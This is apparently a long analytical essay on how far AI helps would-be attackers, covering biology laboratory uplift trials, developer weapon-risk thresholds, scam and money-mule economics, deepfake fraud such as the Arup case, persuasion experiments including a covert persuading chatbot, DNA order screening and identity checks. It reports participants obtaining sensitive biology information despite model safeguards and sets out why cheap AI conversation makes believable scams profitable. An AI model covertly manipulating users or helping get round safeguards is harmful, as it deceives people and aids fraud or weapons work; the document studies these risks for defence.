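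Models now do far better on the test than people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 58% for the model, compared with an average of 22% for human experts. The experts scored 21% on the questions without images, so the images do not explain why they found the test hard.

The experts who averaged 22% are still the people who can do the laboratory work. In a laboratory they can look at a failed experiment, repeat part of it or ask a colleague, none of which they can do when answering a written question. The test measures one part of laboratory skill, and a model can be much better than an expert at that part without being able to replace the expert.

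Novices also improve greatly with AI when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

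Written tests can still overstate a model's ability. *LABBench2* (2026) made an earlier biology test more realistic by asking for open-ended answers and making models find information in files or other sources. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46%, depending on the model, and even this harder version involves no laboratory work.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published test of AI advice for hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the team gave 153 people access to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques.

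A statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet without access to AI tools. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. All participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for parts of a longer procedure relevant to biosecurity. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from. Before the trial, the team chose completion of all three core tasks as the main measure of success.

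| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Completed the cell-culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

AI access made no significant difference to the main outcome. In cell culture (growing cells in the laboratory), the difference between people with and without AI access narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended regularly (P = 0.025), but this comparison is less reliable because AI access may have affected who kept attending.

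Other results favoured AI more consistently. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers used a statistical model to combine the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

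Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second week and the last, AI users came to think the models had helped them less, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used the models most did no better at cell culture than those who used them least.

Cell culture was also much easier for the internet group than the researchers had expected. They had predicted difficulty because it relies on tacit skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the group managed it with no mentor and no AI, which supports Revill and Jefferson's claim that ordinary information technology had already eroded part of this barrier.

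### What the null result can exclude

The 95% interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the trial is compatible with anything from about 2% to 17% succeeding with it. This is strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence on whether the models doubled a small chance of success.

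Only nine people completed the core tasks, and two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, far above what they observed. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

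Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The barrier would still be high for a single would-be attacker, since seven in eight would fail within the eight weeks. But if many people across society were trying, about twice as many would get past this step. Both points are accurate, and people who disagree about the trial sometimes seem to be focusing on different ones.

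The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because the team supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't require anyone to combine the parts. It was harder in others, because participants had about 156 hours and could not study the subject between sessions, while a determined person might spend a year on it.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with results more favourable to the AI group. Three of the five participants with an AI model completed a routine procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. With only ten participants, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even if AI made no difference. Staff also helped participants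 who got stuck.

### Bad advice and unpractised hands

A reanalysis published in November 2026 complicates the idea that lack of practice explains the low completion rates in the larger trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. That task began with planning decisions that people could make entirely on a computer.

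According to the notebooks, only 29 of the 60 people who ordered materials finished with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) completed the task. The problem had appeared to be the laboratory work because the original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen suitable materials, of whom only 12 succeeded. Many of the 56 had also ordered unsuitable materials and then used those instead.

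The chance of success can therefore be divided into two steps:

0.48 × 0.41 = 0.20,

where 0.48 is the share with a workable plan and 0.41 is the share of those who then succeeded by hand. Perfect planning would have roughly doubled the number of successes, from 12 to about 25, with no improvement in anybody's manual skill. Perfect manual skill would have multiplied it by 2.4. On these figures, planning and practice were almost equally important barriers.

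The estimate for planning is probably too high, because people who chose a good plan may also have been better in the laboratory. The reanalysis also covers only one task and only the group with AI, so it doesn't show how many people in the internet group failed for the same reason. It still weakens the claim that the trial measured only the barrier of tacit skill, since bad advice from the models caused some participants to fail.

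The reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. The trial's result may therefore be out of date for the part of the work done on a computer. But seventeen people failed despite having a workable plan, and better planning advice would not have helped them. It is not known how much newer models could have helped them at the bench, and repeating the trial with such models would be the best way to find out.

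Asking the right question is also a skill, which helps explain why models can beat experts on written tests and still give novices little help. An expert who writes a test question has already noticed what matters and described it in the correct terms, whereas a novice at the bench may not realise that anything is wrong. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide.

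Novices also have trouble judging a model's answers. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. These errors included figures that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses.

AI agents also have trouble deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points, and graded the agents' choices against the laboratories' decisions. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint, but a novice probably could not.

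### What developers concluded in 2026

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

| 2026 | Model | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
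| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as reached | Not reached, but less clearly than before |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | – | Not reached |

Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident about whether a model has passed the lower threshold, so it treats the threshold as reached and applies the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. This doesn't show that novices succeed in the laboratory with the model's help, so it isn't comparable to the 5.2% in Hong's trial.

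Anthropic's judgment on the higher threshold was closest in June, when it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and errors that only experts would catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that several of these weaknesses had not improved.

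Most of this evidence concerns planning. In one exercise, Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled in using AI and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the non-specialists', and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical details that the model had missed.

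AI had therefore almost closed a gap in expertise, but the gap was between people who already had doctorates in biology. No team had to make its plan work in a laboratory. As a test, Anthropic asked its own fellows, who had technical backgrounds, to plan an attack. Experts rated the plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the practical details.

Mythos 5.2 saves skilled people even more time on such exercises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the graders' estimate that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not reach the higher threshold, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what score would. He also doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden improvement. The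 lack of a clear passing score is especially important to forecasters, who cannot predict when a model will reach a threshold if its developer sets it after seeing the results.

### Guidance through a camera

A model that could watch a novice work might replace part of what a mentor does, because it could detect mistakes that the novice would never think to mention. YouTube's popularity in Hong's trial suggests that people learn some laboratory skills better by seeing than by reading. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so the trial was a weak test of visual guidance.

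Before their main experiment, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers also found the video and sound distracting and went back to reading. The researchers switched to a text-based model, which seemed to solve the equipment problem, although its long answers slowed people down.

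This is a software problem, which scale has often reduced, and developers are working on it. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced 100 routine tasks that require agents to interpret raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests based on published figures may miss. A model that handled such results well would be more useful to a novice than one that could only explain the theory.

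A model watching a novice through a camera would still miss some of the information a mentor uses. A camera does not register how firmly someone is pressing, and many errors are not visible until the cells die days later. Visual guidance would probably make each failed attempt more informative, and so shorten the practice a novice needs without eliminating it.

### Hired laboratories and robots

An attacker who lacks a skill could also pay someone who has it. Commercial laboratories do routine work for customers, and even in Hong's trial an outside company performed one of the analyses. For the steps a company will accept, the barrier shifts from skill to money and the company's checks on its customers and their orders.

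In an automated laboratory, robots supply the manual skill, and a model can supply the instructions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites systems that planned and carried out physical experiments without human direction, and a study in which AI agents did better than the median expert at laboratory-automation tasks. Someone with access to such a laboratory might therefore need little practice at the bench. But the laboratory's owner can refuse the work or notice what the robots are making.

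These laboratories still need skilled people. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots working around the clock on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, with students stepping in when something goes wrong. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes "building blocks" that Google is developing for autonomous laboratories. For now, AI has changed desk work more than laboratory work. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

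Factory robots are a misleading guide to how soon robots will take over laboratory bench work. The soldering robot described earlier nearly doubled throughput at its stage, but it repeated one job at a station set up for it. A novice in a laboratory handles many kinds of containers and instruments, often with clear liquids and living material that changes from day to day. A factory inspector can usually find a bad joint within minutes and discard the part, but a contaminated laboratory sample may look normal and spoil all the work that follows.

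Long sequences also demand extraordinary reliability. Suppose a piece of bench work takes 50 separate actions and any undetected error ruins it.

| Success rate for each action | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Even a robot that succeeds 95% of the time, which would be impressive in a demonstration, would be nearly useless for this work without someone to catch its mistakes. As with long computer intrusions, a small gain in reliability could suddenly increase the number of completed experiments.

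Better advice will probably matter sooner than robots for a lone novice, since human hands can already manage many of the movements. In the reanalysed task, 41% of the people with a workable plan succeeded after at most eight weeks in the laboratory. General-purpose robots would matter more to a group that wanted to repeat the work many times or had nobody willing to do it, but the group would first have to buy the robots or get permission to use someone else's.

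## Money, audiences, materials and identity checks

A group with its own robots and laboratory would still need someone to sell it materials, just as a fraudster with a perfect voice clone still needs a bank account. A model cannot supply the materials or the account, but it can help an attacker deceive the people who control them, and it can cheaply do the work that used to make this deception too expensive.

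### Plenty of passwords, few people to move the money

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that stealing a bank password is much easier than stealing the money. The argument starts from Regulation E, an American rule that limits a consumer's loss to $50 when someone else makes an electronic transfer from their account. Most banks refund everything. If a password were enough to make an untraceable, irreversible transfer, any customer could send money to her own secret account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks can offer the refund only because they can usually reverse transfers that customers report as theft.

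Thieves therefore rely on money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on by a method the bank cannot reverse. Many mules think they have found a job working from home. Florêncio and Herley follow a stolen $9,000 through the account of a mule who keeps a tenth as commission.

| | Before anyone notices | After the bank reverses the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
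| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief ends up stealing from the mule, and most mules can be used for only one transfer. Florêncio and Herley cite a 2010 Cisco estimate that there could be 10,000 stolen credentials for every one that the available mules could handle. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Their earlier paper, *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), calls mule recruitment the true bottleneck in online fraud. If that is right, an AI system that stole ten times as many passwords would add almost nothing to the losses.

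Banks' success in recovering money supports the argument. In five thefts from American organisations that Florêncio and Herley list, banks blocked or reversed about 79% of the $5 million taken. The evidence from criminal markets is weaker. Sellers asked $500 for credentials to accounts supposedly holding $10 million, a price that makes little sense if the accounts are easy to empty. But Florêncio and Herley also warn that many sellers lie and that nobody had published an observation of a completed sale, so the price may be low only because the credentials were fake.

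Better models could ease the shortage of mules in two ways. They could help fraudsters recruit mules, because recruitment depends on persuasion and AI makes persuasion less work. They could also help fraudsters open accounts under false names. In 2011 this meant appearing in person at a branch, usually in front of a camera. Many banks now accept a photograph of an identity document and a short video, which face-swapping software may be able to fake. Neither method stops the bank from freezing an account after the first bad transfer, so fraudsters would still need a constant supply of new accounts.

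More seriously, the argument covers only stolen passwords. A parent who sends money to someone she believes is her daughter has authorised the payment herself, so Regulation E generally doesn't protect her. Fraudsters can therefore use voice cloning to get around the bank's main safeguard. They still need an account to receive the money, but they have more time before anyone complains, and the bank has less reason to reverse the payment.

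Governments can restore banks' incentive to look for mules' accounts. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims who were tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the receiving bank now loses money when it fails to notice a mule's account. This incentive comes from regulation, and better voice cloning would not remove it.

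### Why scammers put sceptics off

The best-known advance-fee scam promises a share of a fortune in return for a small payment, and often comes from a supposed Nigerian official. Herley, in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), argues that the absurd story helps the scammer. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but somebody has to carry on a long conversation with each person who replies. A ridiculous email discourages people who would eventually have seen through the scam, so the scammer doesn't waste hours on them.

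Let d be the share of people who would pay in the end, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of a conversation that leads nowhere. Talking to everyone is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C).

At Herley's illustrative cost of $20 per attempt and an assumed gain of $2,000, a scammer needs at least one person in 101 to pay in order to break even. If an AI system can hold the conversation for 20 cents, one in about 10,000 is enough.

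The change also affects which email the scammer should send. Suppose an absurd email brings 1,000 replies, 20 from people who will pay, and a believable one brings 20,000 replies, 60 from people who will pay.

| Email | Victims | Profit at $20 per failed conversation | Profit at 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 20 | $20,400 | $39,804 |
| Believable | 60 | −$278,800 | $116,012 |

A believable scam email loses ruinous amounts of money when the scammer relies on human labour, but with AI it earns nearly three times as much as an absurd one and finds three times as many victims. Sceptical people used to be protected because they were unprofitable to target, and they lose that protection even though they are no more gullible than before. Wasting a scammer's time, which some people do as a hobby, also stops working as a possible defence when that time costs nothing.

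*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) defines an attack as scalable if doubling the number of targets adds much less than double the cost. Sending spam met this definition, but researching a target, guessing the answers to her security questions and keeping up a long deception did not, because each required work on one person at a time. Language models can now do much of that work. Turning access into money, the other obstacle the paper describes, depends less on conversation and has changed less.

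Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects to the email theory because Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may send the absurd ones and mostly fail. If so, the profit condition still holds, since it depends only on labour being expensive, but it would explain less about how scammers behave.

Profits would fall below those in the table. Florêncio and Herley point out that anyone can enter this business, so new thieves keep arriving until the average return is no better than elsewhere. The newcomers also provoke countermeasures and make the public warier. Cheap conversation should therefore increase the number of scam attempts more reliably than it increases any one scammer's income.

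### The Arup fraud

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, transferred about $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) calls it the most widely reported case of its kind.

According to Hong Kong police, the employee doubted the original email, which asked for a secret transaction, until seeing familiar colleagues on the call. A video call was a reasonable way to check an email while ordinary criminals couldn't fake a meeting, but by 2024 a faked call could make a fraud more convincing, as it did here.

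The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, an average of $5 million per account. Moving the whole sum through mules who could each handle slightly less than $10,000 would have taken more than 2,500 of them. Large companies often make payments of this size, so impersonating their managers largely avoids the shortage of mules that limits thefts from individuals. The fraudsters still needed five accounts that could receive millions without being blocked immediately, and AI probably didn't help much with getting them.

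### What the fraud figures count

Official figures show that AI-related fraud is increasing rapidly, but not how much of it there is. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from victims in the United States. Raza finds that complaints flagged as involving synthetic media grew more than tenfold over the years for which the centre has reported them, and puts the losses in the billions of dollars. However, she avoids dollar amounts in her own comparison because the FBI counts many of these cases under business email compromise, a broad category that includes frauds without AI.

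The complaints miss some cases and wrongly include others. Victims can report a cloned voice only if they realise it was cloned, and listeners in Barrington's study recognised clones just 61% of the time. Some people who sent money to an ordinary impostor will blame AI because they have read about voice cloning. Part of any increase in flagged complaints may also come from more frequent flagging rather than more AI-enabled fraud.

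Other widely repeated numbers are harder to use. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* (October 2024) says AI-enabled financial fraud rose by 700% in 2023 and cites predictions of losses up to $40 billion by 2027. A 700% rise could mean going from 10 cases to 80 or from 10,000 to 80,000. Long before these figures, Herley warned that popular estimates of cybercrime losses rested on bad statistics and were wrong by orders of magnitude.

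Dollar totals and victim counts also give different pictures. Raza reports that voice-clone scams aimed at families make up a larger share of incidents than frauds like Arup's, yet it would take 5,000 family frauds of $5,000 each to equal Arup's loss. The figures are good enough to establish that criminals now use this technology routinely, but even a perfect count would not measure uplift, meaning how much fraud the technology has added.

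### Reaching an audience

Propaganda needs attention rather than a bank account. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown because making false content was rarely the hard part. They consider three ways AI might make misinformation worse.

AI could increase the quantity of misinformation, but the internet already contains far more than anyone reads, and a small minority with a strong appetite for it do most of the reading. AI could also improve the quality, but photo-editing software had made convincing fakes possible for decades, and people who spread falsehoods mostly kept to simpler methods, such as putting a false caption on a real picture. AI could also tailor messages to each reader, but those messages would still have to reach their readers, and there was little evidence that tailoring makes them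 much more persuasive.

In a CSIS experiment, people correctly distinguished real from synthetic media 51.2% of the time, barely better than chance, so quality was no longer an obstacle. Yet CSIS found that AI had spread faster in fraud than in promoting false narratives, where editing real footage or showing it out of context still worked well and cost little.

The part of the 2023 argument about persuasion has held up less well. People then usually compared AI persuasion to an article or an advertisement, which a reader can ignore, but a model in conversation can answer each objection as it comes up.

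### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. The table shows the change in agreement compared with people who chatted about something non-political.

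| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | Further points AI moved them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then had eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the model and see what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

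AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the model to human speed and length, it only matched the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

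In the fourth experiment, people chose how much of a real £1 bonus to give to a charity. Those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more than those who had a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years increased donations by 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the shift in opinion from talking to AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift from talking to a person was no longer detectable. This fading matters a great deal for an election campaign but hardly at all for a fraud, because the parent only has to believe the caller until the payment goes through.

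On the phone, the model would lose the advantage of writing long messages instantly, because people can't listen much faster than they talk. The results for the slowed-down model suggest it would then be about as persuasive as a coached debater, although the experiments did not test speech. That is still far more persuasive than anyone most fraudsters could hire, and the model would be available cheaply at any hour.

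### Eight weeks in the background

All these participants had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people have not agreed. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

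Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot could argue only when its subject came up, so the experiment does not separate the effect of hiding the intention from the effect of having few chances to argue. This hardly matters for a forecast about audiences, because a real campaign would face both problems. The result is especially informative about the owner of a popular chatbot, the one actor who already has an enormous audience. Even with that access, slipping arguments into everyday use achieved little on this issue. The result might be different for a subject that people ask about every day.

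Campaigns have run into the same barrier. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that in the American midterm elections, one campaign's text-message chatbot got a reply from 1.7% of the voters it contacted, or 170 out of every 10,000. If those 170 changed their answers at the same rate as the people in the open conversation, about 36 would change, or 0.36% of those contacted. That could decide a very close election, but only if the effect lasted until polling day.

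Tadepalli gives most weight to the overall results. Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-made advertising, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by around four points. This is weak evidence, because polling errors have many causes and the spending was on advertisements rather than conversations. The reply rate is better evidence of where the bottleneck is.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates the cost of getting a voter to receive a message from the chance that the voter accepts it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) gives that paper's estimate as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. Generating the text costs almost nothing, so most of the cost with AI is probably the cost of getting voters' attention. Later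 models are more persuasive, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that they outperform standard campaign advertisements. Greater persuasiveness lowers the cost per persuaded voter because fewer conversations fail, but it doesn't make more people reply.

Scams that begin with a message to a stranger face a similar filter, but a fraudster can succeed with a reply rate that would be useless to a politician. The scammer in the earlier example made a profit from 60 people in a million, while winning an election requires the support of a large share of a particular population.

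### Controlled materials and screened orders

Physical materials are a barrier because someone has to supply them. Governments license the purchase of some chemicals, disease agents and nuclear materials, and require exporters of certain goods to find out who the end user will be. Suppliers are also supposed to report orders that make no sense for the customer. Many companies that make DNA to order check each request against lists of dangerous sequences and confirm that the buyer is a genuine laboratory.

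A suspicious order can lead to an investigation as well as a refused sale, so a failed attempt to buy is risky, unlike a failed attempt to find a flaw in a copy of a program. These controls also work against people whose skills nobody has measured, which is useful because the evidence on novices in laboratories is uncertain.

Screening is difficult mainly because almost all customers are honest. Suppose one order in a million is malicious, and a screening system flags 95% of malicious orders and 1% of legitimate ones. In a million orders, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms and will probably catch the malicious order. If a person spends $50 worth of time on each alarm, the checks cost $500,000. A company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to set the system to flag fewer orders. Herley's scammers also had to find a few people in a large crowd, and AI can help suppliers as it helps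 scammers, by lowering the cost of checking each case. If software did most of the checking and each alarm cost $1 to resolve, the supplier could afford a much stricter system.

Models could weaken order screening by making a false customer look real. Writing a plausible research plan or building a website for an imaginary company used to take expertise and time. Checking documents alone will therefore become less reliable, much as identifying someone by voice has. Checking with an independent institution or inspecting the premises should remain more reliable, because the attacker does not control the answer.

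AI can also produce designs that lists of known dangers do not cover. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a Microsoft-led team, showed that some DNA screening software missed proteins that AI had redesigned. They told the software's makers before publishing, and updates enabled the software to catch most of the proteins it had missed. The lists will need continual updating, so this barrier will be more expensive to maintain, but it is still useful.

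How many suppliers screen their buyers matters more than how well the best of them do it, because a buyer who finds one that does not check can ignore the rest. Laboratory equipment that lets users make controlled materials themselves would move the decision about whom to supply from each order to the original sale of the machine. Such gaps depend mostly on law and commerce, so governments could close them or leave them open regardless of how AI models change.

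### Rebuilding identity checks

Some banks used to let customers identify themselves by voice. In *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* (2023), the journalist Joseph Cox described getting past such a check with a clone of his own voice. In March 2024, OpenAI described its own voice-cloning system and recommended that banks phase out voice authentication. The check had relied on voices being hard to imitate, and no adjustment could restore that difficulty for long.

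The replacement checks rely on things a cloned voice doesn't provide. In a call-back, the person who receives a request hangs up and dials a number they already have. Sounding exactly like the daughter doesn't help a fraudster, because the parent's call goes to the daughter's own phone. To defeat the check, the fraudster would have to take control of her line or make sure she doesn't answer.

A code word relies on a secret instead. In December 2024, the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase to confirm each other's identity. If they choose it at random and never write it online, a model cannot predict it. A shared memory can also work. In 2024, a Ferrari executive suspicious of a caller claiming to be his chief executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

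Companies can also require a second person to approve large payments. If an impostor can fool each approver 20% of the time and the two decide independently, he succeeds 4% of the time. But if the second approver usually trusts the first, and agrees 80% of the time, he succeeds 16% of the time, so the second approval adds little protection. In the meeting at Arup, the employee saw several colleagues who all seemed to confirm the request, but their confirmations weren't independent because a single group of criminals controlled them all.

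None of these checks gets weaker as voice clones improve, so they are a better long-term defence than training people to recognise a cloned voice. But AI may still help a caller talk someone out of using them, and an AI agent that breaks into a company's systems may be able to change the telephone number on file.

### Whether defence catches up

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that in several kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

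The search for software flaws is one of their examples, and a simplified calculation illustrates it. Suppose the attacker and the defender each have a chance p of finding a particular flaw, and the defender fixes whatever he finds. The attacker can use the flaw only if he finds it and the defender does not, which has probability p × (1 − p). If both search a little and p is 10%, the attacker gets a usable flaw 9% of the time. If p is 50%, he gets one 25% of the time. If both search so thoroughly that p is 90%, his chance falls back to 9%.

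Order screening and payment checks could follow the same path. When few companies use call-backs, cheaper calls mostly benefit fraudsters. Once nearly every large payment is confirmed by a call-back, extra fraudulent calls achieve little. The theory doesn't predict when this shift happens, and it assumes that the defender's effort grows with the attacker's. A bank can keep up by buying more computing power to examine payments, but a parent can't increase their attention to match.

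### The cost of checking, and the days when nobody does

Every check takes time from honest people. If a company makes 10,000 payments a month and spends ten minutes calling back to verify each one, it needs almost 1,700 hours a month, or about ten full-time employees. Checking only the 200 largest payments takes 33 hours, but a fraudster who learns the threshold can ask for slightly less.

People also skip checks, especially when a superior is impatient or the last thousand requests were all genuine. If a call-back stops 95% of frauds when staff make it, and they make it 80% of the time, 24% of frauds get through. A perfect call-back would reduce this only to 20%, while getting staff to make the call 95% of the time would reduce it to about 10%. Real results are likely to be worse, because fraudsters choose moments when people are in a hurry, and a caller who sounds like the boss can claim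 there is no time to check.

Better models can weaken identity checks by persuading employees to skip them. They can invent a believable emergency and answer every doubt politely for as long as it takes. The best protection is to leave the employee no choice, for example with a payment system that won't release the money until someone has recorded the call-back. The system will sometimes delay a payment that really is urgent, and managers who lose a deal that way may ask for an exception.

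Families have no payment system to enforce the rule. The parent in the telephone fraud can hang up and call the daughter, which takes a minute and costs nothing. This check fails if the daughter is asleep or on a plane, and the fraudster may learn from her public posts when that will be.

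## How past forecasts about these barriers turned out

Between 2018 and 2023, the best-known forecasts about deepfakes were mostly about elections and propaganda rather than scam calls to parents. They mixed claims about barriers, such as how much footage a convincing fake would need, with claims about harm, such as whether a fake would swing an election. Several forecasters were right about one and wrong about the other.

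### Hwang's assessment of 2020

In July 2020, Tim Hwang assessed deepfakes for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. He expected crude deepfakes to become easier to make, but thought detection software could keep them "largely at bay". He thought tailored deepfakes, made by technically sophisticated groups for a particular operation, were a greater long-term threat. He expected training time, the availability of data and the need to avoid attribution to limit how these groups used them.

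The limits on time and data were real but temporary. They still applied to Chris Ume's Tom Cruise videos in early 2021, but by October 2026 one photograph was enough for a face swap. Samsung's 2019 work on animating faces was an early sign of this change.

In *Deepfakes* (2020), which a NATO-affiliated research centre had published two months earlier, Hwang explained why such limits might not last. Training a model can take experts and several expensive processors, he wrote, but anyone can copy the finished model, which is a small piece of software. He expected the balance of costs and benefits to change but gave no date, so readers could not tell how long the data barrier would last.

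He was right that deepfakes would become a consumer product, but the consumer products did not stay crude. By January 2024, a cheap commercial service could clone the American president's voice. Because the same service could imitate almost anyone, the distinction between crude fakes for everyone and tailored fakes for experts had largely disappeared.

His claim about detection has held up worst. Helmus reports that in a contest run by Facebook, detectors were 82% accurate on a public collection of deepfakes but only 65% accurate on ones the entrants had never seen. Suppose a detector is right 65% of the time on both real and fake videos, and one upload in a thousand is fake. In a million uploads, it would catch 650 of the 1,000 fakes and wrongly flag about 350,000 real videos. Clues that a video is fake also stop working once creators know about them. In 2018, researchers reported that faces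 in deepfakes blinked at an unnatural rate, and creators fixed this within weeks.

The need to avoid attribution has lasted longer than Hwang's other limits. Reporters and investigators traced the fake Biden call to the political consultant behind it. Better models do not remove the risk of being caught, although that risk may matter little to a criminal in another country.

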